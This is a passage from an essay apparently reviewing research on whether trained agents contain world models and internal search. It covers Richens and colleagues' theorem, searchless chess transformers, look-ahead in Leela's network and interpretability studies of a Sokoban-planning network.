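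The chance of getting through at most six times is 0.35, and at most seven times is 0.62. The agent therefore goes right when *k* is 6 or less and left when *k* is 7 or more. The experimenter can infer from this switch that the probability of getting through is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts narrow this range, while an imperfect agent widens it because it may switch too early or too late. The experimenter can recover the whole map by repeating this for every state, action and next state.

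Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply to them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as in the theorem.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they can only partly see. An agent that randomizes its actions must therefore still learn about its world.

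The result does not apply to *myopic* agents, whose goals concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic agent's policy puts no useful limits on the probabilities. To reach a neighbouring state, the agent only has to pick the action most likely to work, which doesn't require knowing how likely that is. A myopic agent can still have a model. The cart's searching controller, for example, uses one to look a single step ahead.

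The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent with a single goal, such as a missile, and it doesn't guarantee a good model of very rare events. The later paper *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that an agent generally can't be good at everything, and that it needs an accurate model only of the parts of the world where it performs well. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) likewise derives a partial model from competence at a limited set of tasks.

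These results are about new goals in the same world. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that agents that adapt well to enough changes in the world itself must have learned an approximate causal model. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) compares this with the later result about new goals. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals. It is also closer to what Kenton and colleagues require of an agent.

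### A model in the policy may not be a model in use

These theorems imply little about search, as we can see from a table of shortest routes through the maze with all the doors open. Suppose the robot's destination is the next cell to its right. The table's entry is "right" if there is no wall between the two cells, and another direction if there is. By checking every pair of neighbours in this way, we can recover the complete map from the 10,000 entries. But the table doesn't store the map separately, and a robot that uses the table doesn't search.

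Richens and colleagues note that they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a result that applies much more widely and requires even less of the agent's internal workings. They define a good regulator as one that can keep itself and its environment within a set of acceptable states indefinitely, given a suitable start. They show that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates consistently as it acts and receives information.

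A robot without sensors walks around a square of four cells. It has a counter that goes from 1 to 4 and back to 1, and it moves right at 1, down at 2, left at 3 and up at 4. If it starts in the top left cell with the counter at 1, it is always in the top right cell when the counter is at 2. An observer can therefore treat "2" as the belief "I am in the top right cell". The belief is always true, and it changes correctly with each move. But if somebody moves the robot to another cell, the belief will be false, and the robot cannot find out.

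Virgo and colleagues emphasise that the observer chooses what counts as the agent, what its goal is and how to interpret its states. They also accept that the resulting model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer can give it only one belief, which never changes, while a detective's beliefs change in complicated ways as the evidence eliminates suspects. The theorem covers both, so it can't be used to show that a regulator plans.

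The argument from the number of goals comes closer to showing that an agent needs search. Cifuentes points out that the number of goals of depth *n* grows doubly exponentially with *n*, so a real agent can't store a separate answer for each one and has to work out its actions after it receives the goal.

Even so, the robot doesn't have to search in the sense of comparing candidates by a score. It could use a copy of the maze made of wires, with a wire for every open passage and a switch for every door. The robot connects a battery between its own cell and its destination. If there is a route, current flows, and the robot can follow any wire that carries current away from the cell it has reached. The voltage falls at every step, so the robot never goes in a circle and always arrives, though not always by the shortest route. The wires are a map that works for any destination, but the robot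 never generates or scores a list of routes. This still counts as search in Wentworth's broader sense, because the device takes in a goal and returns a plan.

### Whose goals they are

The ability to reach many goals has some advantages over search as a mark of agency. An experimenter can test for it by giving a system new goals, without having to find a search inside a neural network. The ability also comes in degrees. The robot with the wires does as well on the test as a robot that compares routes.

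Counting goals is too crude a measure, however. A thermostat with a dial from 10 to 30 °C in steps of a tenth of a degree has 201 goals, but they all concern one quantity. Depth, the number of goals an agent must reach in sequence, is more informative. An ordinary thermostat can't warm a room to 25 °C, let it cool to 18 °C and then warm it again unless somebody turns the dial at the right moments.

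A system may reach many goals without having any of its own. A navigation app can plan a route to almost any address, but somebody has to enter the address. Richens and colleagues treat the goal as an input, so their theorem doesn't distinguish an agent that chooses its goals from a tool that is given them. In the terms of Miehling and colleagues, a test of many goals measures autonomy in means but not in ends, so the app would easily score higher than a bacterium. Some safety researchers hope to retarget the search inside a trained network so that people can choose what the network pursues.

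Animals suggest a better test. A thirsty rat heads for water but turns back to its burrow when it smells a cat. It changes its destination because of what it needs and what has happened, without being told to, so its ability to reach many places is part of how it pursues its own ends. This also fits Wentworth's theorem, in which the score stays the same and the situation determines the task.

A system that sets itself different goals as its situation changes seems more of an agent than one that only searches. Simulated annealing compares thousands of options, but always against the same goal. The rat might find its way by comparing routes or by something more like the wires, and it would be strange if its agency depended on which. The rat's goals are hard to identify because there is no list of instructions to read them from. An experimenter has to change the rat's situation and infer them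 from what it does.

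## Chess programs with and without search

Engineers can switch off a chess program's search, keep the game, the goal and even the same neural network, and measure how much worse the program plays. This comes close to isolating the effect of search. Experimenters can't do the same with a rat, because they can't remove whatever ability it has to compare routes and leave the rest of the animal unchanged.

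### How a program searches a game tree

Suppose White has three candidate moves and Black has two replies to each. The program scores each resulting position by estimating White's chance of winning, in percent.

| White's move | Score after Black's reply 1 | Score after Black's reply 2 | Score passed back to the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| Knight to the centre | 50 | 55 | 50 |
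| Castle | 45 | 60 | 45 |

Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so each move is worth only the lower of its two scores. White picks the knight move because it has the highest of these lower scores. The queen's capture has the best average, but the average is irrelevant because Black doesn't reply at random.

Looking further ahead can change the decision. Suppose that after the reply that scored 20, White has a check that raises the score to 70. White would play the check, so the queen's capture is now worth 70, the lower of 90 and 70. If looking deeper doesn't change the other moves' scores, the program takes the pawn.

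With about 30 legal moves in each position, there are 900 sequences of two moves (one by each side), 810,000 sequences of four and 729 million of six. A program therefore has to stop at some depth and estimate who is winning. It can also skip some positions. Once it has calculated that the knight move scores 50 and that one reply to castling scores 45, it can skip the other reply, because that reply can't raise castling's score above 45. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, prunes its search this way.

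In *Selection vs Control*, Demski says a controller with a search like this inside it seems clearly "agent-like". Its model of the game, its scores and its procedure for choosing a move correspond to beliefs, goals and plans. Demski also says the best way we know to make a powerful controller is to put a search inside it. Later chess networks provide a test of that claim.

### Learning the engine's scores

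Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to teach a network what Stockfish finds by searching. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion scores. Running the moves one at a time would have taken about 8,864 days. They trained transformers, the type of network that language models use, to predict the score from the position and the move. The largest had 270 million parameters.

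The trained network scores every legal move, and the program plays the one with the highest score without working through the opponent's replies. The network isn't a lookup table, since nearly every game soon reaches a position that wasn't in the training data. It solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33 percent of their starting positions had appeared in training. Stockfish solved 99.8 percent.

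Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A lead of 400 Elo points predicts that the stronger player will take about 91 percent of the points in a match. In fast games against people on Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues called grandmaster level. Against other programs it reached only 2299. Stockfish reached 2713 with the same 50 milliseconds per move that it had when it was the network's teacher. The 414-point gap predicts that Stockfish would take about 92 percent of the points in a match against the network.

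Later researchers have been more cautious about the network's strength. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" because Lichess ratings run well above over-the-board ratings, and because nobody has tested these networks in slow games. *CHSM8* (2026) rates the same 270-million-parameter network at about 2500, measured against Stockfish.

Some of the gap between the network and its teacher comes from imperfect copying, so a better way to measure the value of search is to compare the same network with and without it. Ruoss and colleagues did this with the networks of two engines, Leela Chess Zero and AlphaZero. Leela's network was rated 2292 when it chose moves directly and 2858 with search. AlphaZero's rose from 1777 to 2470. Compared with a program that used the network to score the positions one move ahead, search added less, 440 points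 for Leela and 478 for AlphaZero.

More recent results also suggest that search improves play. *CHSM8* reports that a network called ChessLFM gains about 310 points from its own search, but takes 759 milliseconds per move instead of 24. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a 191-million-parameter network for Leela, which Miłosz and colleagues call the strongest of the searchless networks. When Leela's developers added it to their full engine, which uses search, the engine won several elite tournaments in which Stockfish also played. So Demski's claim about the best way to build a powerful controller still holds in chess, although a controller without search can now beat nearly every human player.

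### Is the network less of an agent than its teacher?

Under the 2019 definition of an optimizer, chess programs with and without search differ less than the word "searchless" suggests. The program that Ruoss and colleagues built still compares candidate moves by a score before it acts, much as the searching controller for the cart compared pushes, but it does not search a tree of replies.

They also trained a version that predicts Stockfish's chosen move directly. It still gives every move a probability and picks the highest, but a network that labels photographs does the same with labels, so this alone shouldn't count as search. In tests with a small network, the version that scored moves solved 83.3 percent of puzzles and the version that predicted the chosen move solved 65.7 percent. This is weak evidence that comparing moves helps, because the version that scored moves also had far more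 training data.

A more telling difference appeared in games that the network had almost won. In one game, a small version of it could have forced checkmate in three moves but started on a line that would take five. Stockfish's labels gave every forced mate a score of 100 percent, so the network's training did not favor the quicker one. The network also has no memory of its earlier moves, so it might keep switching between winning lines until the game was drawn. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by using Stockfish to choose the move whenever the network's top five moves all scored above 99 percent, which means the "searchless" player did use search in those positions.

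A person who wandered like this in a won game would seem not to be trying to win, but the network's wandering comes partly from its training labels. A network trained to score quicker mates higher would probably wander less. Stockfish doesn't need to remember a plan either, because it can find the mate again on every turn and count how many moves remain.

Unfamiliar positions are a fairer test of what search adds. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), the 270-million-parameter network's rating drops from 2750 in ordinary chess to somewhere nearer amateur level in Chess960. Search would probably reduce the drop, because it works out replies from the rules for how pieces move, which shuffling doesn't change.

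Changing the goal should widen the difference between the two programs, as it did with the two cart controllers. In one variant of chess, a player can also win by bringing the king to the centre of the board. Once given this rule, an engine that searches can immediately find any such win within its search depth, whereas the network would need new labels and more training. But neither program would detect the rule change by itself, so neither passes the causal test of Kenton and colleagues.

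The network therefore seems to be less of an agent than its teacher in one respect, because it can find a way to its goal in a narrower range of situations. In an ordinary game, it is more like a weaker player than a different kind of thing. Judging by the case of AlphaGo's policy network, the test of Orseau and colleagues also gives much the same result for both programs.

### Future moves inside Leela's network

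A chess network run without an external search may still search internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for internal search in a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, which they ran without the engine's search. The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers, called *activations*, for each of the 64 squares, so they could check what it stores about each square.

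In one puzzle, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

To test this, they changed the board slightly, such as by adding or removing a piece, so that the winning move no longer worked. They ran the network on both boards, then ran it on the original again, replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If this made the network less likely to choose the winning move, its choice must have depended on information in the replaced activations. They repeated this for each square and layer in 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve and a weaker version could not.

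Replacing the tenth-layer activations for the square of White's next move, such as h4, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Replacing those for the most important other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, which would reduce 50 percent to about 37 percent. This comparison excludes the altered square and the square of the first move, which matter for obvious reasons.

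They also found a part of the twelfth layer that often carries information from the square of White's next move back to the square of the first move. When they set the single number that controls this link to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a *probe*, a small program that reads the activations and guesses where White's next move will land. It was right 92 percent of the time, while a probe trained on a network with random settings was right 15 percent of the time, so the probe wasn't working out the answer by itself.

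These results are good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, but they don't show that it searches. A search compares several lines of play, and Jenner and colleagues looked at only one line in each puzzle, in positions chosen because they seemed to require look-ahead. A network that had learned to recognise "knight sacrifice, then rook mate" as a single pattern might also represent the rook's move. This network was trained on the results of an earlier engine's tree searches, so it had many such patterns to learn.

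In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for evidence that the network compares lines of play. He used 609 positions with two good lines, in which the network gave each line a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square of the later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line, as we should expect if it compares the lines by where they lead. He also found weak traces of moves further ahead, up to White's fourth move in the line.

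Even so, Cruz says he can't tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A tree search depends on the opponent's replies, but neither study found much direct effect from disrupting the square of a separate reply. Probes could still recover some information about the replies, and Jenner and colleagues suggest that Black's reply may be obvious in most of their puzzles.

### When look-ahead loses the argument

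A tree search program plays the move with the best score. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that look-ahead inside Leela's network doesn't always determine the move in this way. They worked out which move the network would output if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, stopping at an earlier layer would have given the winning move, but the final output was a different one.

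The same tests as before found the future moves in these puzzles, so the look-ahead was working. But 87.3 percent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers tend to favour safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had got wrong. The full engine also solved such puzzles when given enough search.

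*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which White can give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen. A newer Leela network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. A program that searched even one move ahead would find the mate. Lin and colleagues also traced the computations behind different candidate moves and found that they run largely in parallel, which looks more like scoring several moves side by side than exploring a tree.

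All of this evidence comes from puzzles, which are an unusual sample of chess positions. Miłosz and colleagues found that training a Leela network on puzzles alone made it better at tactics but about 260 Elo points weaker in games. The network may therefore rely less on look-ahead in games than in puzzles.

### A grandmaster with one second to move

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares such networks to a grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster probably doesn't search a tree but relies on quick judgements. Years of play, including many slow searches, formed those judgements, so the move approximates what a slow search would find. According to the post, neural networks probably work similarly, using a messy collection of shortcuts and some search-like parts. This is partly because a network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited number of steps in sequence,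 and fifteen steps of tree search would probably produce worse chess than fifteen layers of good shortcuts.

The findings about Leela fit this description well. They also fit the post's claim that internal optimization is a matter of degree, since the network appears to look ahead in some positions and along some lines, and sometimes does not use the result.

We don't think that grandmasters stop being agents when they play fast. This doesn't show that Leela's network is an agent too, because a grandmaster who notices that a position is dangerous can stop to think when the clock allows. The network does the same amount of computation for a forced recapture as for a difficult sacrifice, like a grandmaster who never has more than one second for any move. Such a player could still try to win and respond to the opponent, but couldn't check a first impression. The full engine can, which is how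 it finds winning moves that its network misses.

### Control inside search

A search also has to decide what to examine next. Leela's engine uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which returns many times to promising moves and looks further along them each time. Leaving out some constants, the engine gives each move a priority of

*Q* + *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

where *Q* is the average score found for the move so far, *P* is the probability the network gave it at the start, *n* is the number of times the engine has examined it and *N* is the number of examinations of all the moves together.

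Suppose the engine has examined moves 16 times. It has examined move A ten times, with an average score of 0.6 and a starting probability of 0.5, so A's priority is 0.6 + 0.5 × 4/11, or 0.78. It has examined move B three times, with an average of 0.5 and a starting probability of 0.3, so B's priority is 0.8. A third move, C, has a priority of 0.6. The engine therefore examines B, even though A has the better average. If the new examination gives B a score of 0.3, B's average drops to 0.45 and its priority to 0.70. A's priority is now 0.79, so the engine examines A next.

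The engine's search is a feedback loop. Each result changes where the engine looks next, and it can't get back the time it spends on a bad line. *Selection vs Control* describes the skill in a good search as that of a controller whose target is to find a good option quickly. Such a controller may contain another search. Some algorithms model how scores vary across the options, and when testing an option takes a lot of resources, it can be worth searching that model for the most informative test.

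Leela's full engine has several of these levels. It steers a game by searching a tree, steers the search with priorities, and gets its starting probabilities from a network that may itself compare lines of play. The answer to Demski's question of whether a system is a selection process or a control process can therefore differ at each level.

If a system had to compare alternatives before every step, it would first have to compare ways of comparing them, and so on without end. At some level it has to rely on a routine that involves no search, as Leela's engine does when it calculates the priorities. So a theory that requires search for agency can't require it for every step an agent takes.

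### The outermost loop in people

A chess program's outermost loop is the game, and its programmers chose the goal. Ngo (2026) asks in *On Goal-Models* what the outermost loop is in people. A performing musician keeps correcting small errors, which is control, but first had to choose the piece, and before that the instrument and the career. A student who hopes to run a large company is too far from that goal to steer toward it and has to choose between plans. These choices make selection look like the outer loop and control like the inner one.

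Ngo then asks where people get the standards by which they choose. He suggests that these standards come from another control process, which maintains people's idea of who they are. The outermost loop would then be control after all. For example, someone who thinks "I'm a good person" picks goals and plans that fit this idea and avoids evidence against it.

A commenter objected that the student's choice of career is already control in Demski's sense, because the student will have only one career and has to predict how it will turn out. As a clear case of selection, the commenter described a dancer who learns six dances, performs them all for a coach and keeps the one the coach likes best.

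The objection is right about the career as an event in the world, but the student may still compare five imagined careers before starting one, just as a chess program examines thousands of moves before playing one. The student's choice is therefore outwardly control, but it uses selection internally. The objection doesn't affect Ngo's further claim about identity.

That claim has less support, since Ngo calls the post abstract musings and offers no experiment. When another reader asked where identities come from, the answer was that they have to fit earlier identities and ultimately trace back to whatever the brain once rewarded. This is plausible, but people sometimes compare identities deliberately, for example when they consider converting to a religion. If Ngo is right about the usual case, though, comparing options explains how people pursue their goals better than it explains why they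 have those goals.

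## A Sokoban-playing network that learned to plan

Leela's chess network learned from the results of an engine's tree searches, so it may have partly copied its look-ahead from them. A network trained without such results is a better test of whether search can arise by itself. The most closely studied one plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and researchers who analyzed its internals call it a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

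### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player must push every box in a walled grid onto a target. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull. A box in a corner is permanently stuck, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. The order also matters, since a box already on its target may block the way for another. A single push can make a level unsolvable long before this becomes obvious.

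In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained networks on 900,000 Sokoban levels, each with four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid. A network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and a fraction of a point for every step.

The training was *model-free*. In a model-based program, such as a chess engine, a programmer adds a planning procedure that uses a given or learned model of the program's world. In model-free training, the network outputs moves, and the training algorithm makes a move more likely if it led to more reward than expected. The expectation comes from a second output of the network, which estimates future reward for use in training but doesn't choose the moves. The trained network may still contain a model, because "model-free" describes how people build and train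 a network.

The best all-round network has a memory laid out like the board. Each of its three layers stores a set of numbers for every square and updates them by combining them with those of neighbouring squares. The layers run three times before every move, for nine updates in sequence, and the memory carries over to the next move. Guez and colleagues used standard components and did not copy the structure of any planning algorithm, though the memory's layout does suit a board game. When they replaced this memory with one that had no spatial layout, the share of test levels solved fell from 99 to 74 percent.

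### More time, more levels solved

Guez and colleagues asked what we should say about a network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They judged planning by its effects, an approach they call behaviourist. A planner should cope with new situations, learn from few examples and make good use of extra time to think, so they looked for these abilities.

The network did well on all three. After training on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on the test levels than on the levels it had trained on, while the gap for a smaller version was 33.5 points. With seven boxes instead of four, its performance dropped by only 3.5 percent. To test whether the network could use extra time, the researchers made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network updated its memory. Five networks, each tested on the same 5,000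 fairly difficult levels, solved about 5 percent more of them with the extra steps. The network without a spatial memory did not improve.

A searching program would gain from extra time in this way, and a network whose memory just takes a few steps to settle might too. It is hard to tell the two apart from behaviour alone.

### Reading a plan and rewriting it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues therefore looked inside a network of the same design. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence.

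Bush and colleagues began with probes like those used on Leela's network. One probe read the 32 numbers that a layer stores for a square and predicted in which direction, if any, the player would next push a box off that square. Another predicted from which direction the player would next step onto it. Each probe had only 160 parameters, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on the picture of the board, and it did far worse. The probes on the network's memory hardly improved when they also read the neighbouring squares, which suggests that the network stores each part of its plan at the square concerned.

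When the predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow over successive updates, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the network first forms an obvious route, then replaces it with a longer one when the obvious route turns out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans, but this part of their evidence consists of examples rather than measurements.

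A probe might still read information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues edited the memory to rule this out. A probe scores each direction by multiplying the 32 stored numbers by 32 weights and adding up the results. Adding the weights for "down" to the stored numbers therefore raises the score for "down". They built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route and the weights for a direction that led onto the long one. An edit succeeded only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size. Each figure below is the percentage of successes on 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals.

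| Layer edited | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, random | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The results of the random edits varied a lot from one set of weights to another, so the exact gaps mean little, but the trained probes did better in every comparison. But the levels were simple, and the researchers repeated the "never" edits at every step.

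In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test. They trained their own copy of the network and edited single pushes on difficult standard levels. The box took the new direction 49 percent of the time. The network often resisted pushes that would have trapped a box, which explains some of the failures. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5 percent. In most cases, the network also abandoned a poor plan once they stopped editing, and found a better one.

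### Pacing to gain time

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the player sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box. These loops can be worthwhile even though their version of the game deducts 0.1 points for every step. A four-step loop loses 0.4 points, so if we ignore the smaller rewards and any delay, it raises the expected score when it increases the chance of earning the 10 points for finishing by more than four percentage points.

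They collected 13,702 loops and found that most began within the first five steps of a level, when the plan is least complete. They compared steps inside loops with steps equally far into other levels. At the start of a loop, the plan decoded by the probe matched the player's later moves less well. Its F1 score, which penalises both missing and mistaken arrows, was 51 percent, compared with 68 percent in the other levels. During loops, the score rose by 0.96 points a step, compared with 0.60 in the other levels.

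These figures show that loops and unfinished plans go together, but not that the loops happen because of the extra time they give. Three further experiments support that explanation:

- Six forced thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75 percent of the early loops.
- When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the player followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in 60 percent or more of the levels.
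- They trained new networks that could stand still at a lower cost than moving. The cheaper standing still was, the more it replaced walking in loops, while the total time spent on the two stayed about the same.

Thinking time mainly keeps the network from pushing boxes too early. Without thinking steps, the network failed some levels that it could solve with six. In those failures, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. In one such level, it blocked a second box from reaching its target while pushing the first toward its own.

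Leela's network has to answer after a fixed amount of computation, but this one can get more computation by having the player walk around before pushing a box. It may not do this deliberately. A probe trained to detect pacing did poorly, so the network may not represent that it is gaining time. Training may just have taught it to delay pushing a box while its plan for that box is weak.

### How a route grows

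In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went on to describe how the network builds a plan. They could read the plan from the network's channels, without probes. A *channel* is one of the 32 numbers that a layer stores for each square, taken across the whole board, so the three layers have 96 channels. In a "box down" channel, the number is high at the squares from which the network is going to push a box down. The researchers classed 59 channels as carrying paths and 37 as having other functions.

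To check this, they erased what a group of channels remembered from the previous step while still letting the channels respond to the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, and erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 percent. Erasing only 37 path channels, picked at random, still cut it by 41.3 percent, so group size does not fully explain the difference.

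Suppose a box has to go two squares right and then two squares down. The network first raises the numbers for some pushes next to the box and next to the target. At each update, fixed connections between neighbouring squares extend these partial routes by one square, forward from the box and backward from the target. Connections that continue straight are stronger than those that turn, so routes tend to run straight until something stops them. The route is complete when the two parts meet.

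If a route runs into a wall, the number there becomes negative. The same connections carry the negative value back along the route and weaken it, so another route can take over. The researchers forced such numbers to be positive in 512 levels. This stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85 percent of cases for channels that hold distant moves, and in 49 percent for channels that hold imminent moves.

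The channels for different directions suppress one another at each square, so only the strongest stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, right then down or down then right, both were active at first, but one soon became inactive. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar path channels and connections. The researchers also used their explanation to improve the original network. It could at first solve a zig-zag puzzle only on grids up to 15 × 15, because the signal faded on longer routes. After they made the connections that update its memory 20% stronger, it could solve the puzzle on grids up to 25 × 25.

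### Does it meet the strict definition?

Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it searches through options for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Each part of this definition raises a different question about the Sokoban network.

The network compares options, at least for a single box, but these options are partial routes rather than whole solutions. Two routes can be active at once, and which one survives depends on their relative strength. The researchers can't yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another. On one simple level, it keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target, a plan that a program comparing complete solutions would reject.

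It is less clear what the score is. The natural candidate is the strength of a route's numbers, but this does not measure how much reward the route would earn. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by writing two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one, although longer routes earn less reward. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one was still two squares short, the network chose the shorter one. Normally the network builds both routes from nothing, so it completes the shorter one first and appears to prefer short routes.

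The network could still count as a searcher without comparing route lengths. A program that searches a maze outward, cell by cell, also takes the first route to reach the goal without comparing lengths. But that program has an exact test for success, while the strength of a route in the network also depends on how straight it is and on a built-in bias toward some directions. The network's score therefore mixes the goal with biases about how to reach it.

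The objective is the hardest part to find. Several channels mark the targets, and routes grow backward from them, so in that sense the network represents where the boxes should go. It also handles new target positions in every level. But the rule that boxes belong on targets is spread over the connections that start routes at targets and stop them at walls, so it can't be changed to "boxes belong in corners" by editing one place. One could test whether marking an empty square as a target in the network's memory makes it bring a box there, but that would change only which square it aims for, not the kind of goal it has. The route edits described above change the plan but not the goal, which is why the network could return to a better plan when they stopped.

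The researchers' conclusions about the network have changed. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this. They had looked for a separate value for each plan and found none, and the thinking time a level required didn't track the number of positions that a standard search program had to examine. In 2025, four of the same researchers wrote that their work answers "in the affirmative" the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They were a little more careful in their slides for a 2026 conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, where they wrote that the network has "sort of a value function".

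The main new evidence was the competition between directions, which selects among routes. But nobody has found the separate plan values that the 2024 definition requires, so the change of verdict also depends on treating a route's strength as its value. The 2025 paper says the learned value differs from the training reward because it ignores the penalty for each step. The two differ in this way only if route strength is the network's objective. One could equally say that route strength is a rough signal the network uses to find routes, and that the network has no separate objective.

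On the evidence so far, the network plans, and its plans guide its actions. It also searches, if spreading out from both ends and suppressing the weaker route counts as searching. It resembles the maze robot with the wires, except that in the network rival routes compete. Whether it has an explicitly represented objective depends on how separate an objective has to be from the rest of the network.

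### Why would training produce search?

Hubinger and colleagues gave two main reasons to expect training to produce searchers. Search generalizes because it can work out answers for situations that never came up in training. It is also a compact way to store a complicated policy.

Sokoban has far more positions than the network has parameters, so the network has to compress what a table of moves would store. In an empty 8 × 8 room with fixed targets, there are 635,376 ways to place four identical boxes and 60 squares left for the player, which makes about 38 million positions. A table for this one room would need about thirty times as many entries as the network's 1.29 million parameters. Every new arrangement of walls or targets would need another table, but the network uses the same parameters for all of them.

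Besides a table, another alternative to search is a collection of shortcuts. Critics argued in 2022 that gradient descent does not select for inner search. A search uses much of a network's limited computation on options that it then discards. Ordinary training also puts little direct pressure on a network to be simple. If a network has a million parameters, a million special rules take up no more room in it than a compact search procedure. On this view, training favours whatever gives the best answers with the computation available, which may well be shortcuts.

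Search can be slow in Sokoban. Guez and colleagues report that a conventional tree search, guided by a small network, solved 94 percent of their hardest levels but took 10 hours. A larger network without the tree search solved 80 percent in under 48 minutes.

The results nevertheless favour the argument from generalization over the strongest form of the 2022 argument. Nobody rewarded the network for planning, yet it developed mechanisms that extend routes, withdraw them and choose between them, and these work on levels it has never seen. The competition between directions had already taken shape after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Bush and colleagues also compared versions of their network saved during training and found that extra thinking time began to help as the plans became readable.

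The evidence for compression is weaker. The network is too small to have memorised the positions, but a compact set of rules of thumb might also fit into its 1.29 million parameters. To show that training produced planning because planning is compact, researchers would have to vary the pressure toward simplicity and see whether planning became more or less common.

The 2022 argument does help explain what kind of planning emerged. The network extends many routes in parallel, using local updates that take little computation and rules of thumb such as going straight, rather than generating complete solutions one by one and discarding most of them. Its design also relaxes the limit on computation in ways unavailable to an ordinary network that answers in a single pass. It runs the same connections repeatedly, keeps unfinished work in memory from one move to the next, and gets extra updates by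 pacing when a level is difficult.

For comparison, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network with more than twice as many parameters but no memory between moves. It solved 59 percent of the medium-difficulty levels, compared with 77 percent for the network with memory. A probe could still read future pushes from it, and the plan formed over its early and middle layers. So a readable plan doesn't require repeated computation. It also doesn't prove that a network searched for the plan, since a set of shortcuts could produce one too.

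Studying a small puzzle can settle whether model-free training can produce planning, but not how often it does. Researchers chose Sokoban because players who don't look ahead do badly, and this network because it already behaved like a planner. Few tasks suit a network so well. The whole board is visible, the rules are local and never change, and every square has its own place in the network's memory, so a route can grow across the memory much as a box moves across the board. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but that game is played on a grid too, and they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

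## Language-model agents

A Sokoban-playing network does one job and has clear boundaries, while a language model works on whatever task its text describes, usually as one part of a larger program. Whether we find search depends on which part of that program we examine.

### One pass, a written text or the whole loop

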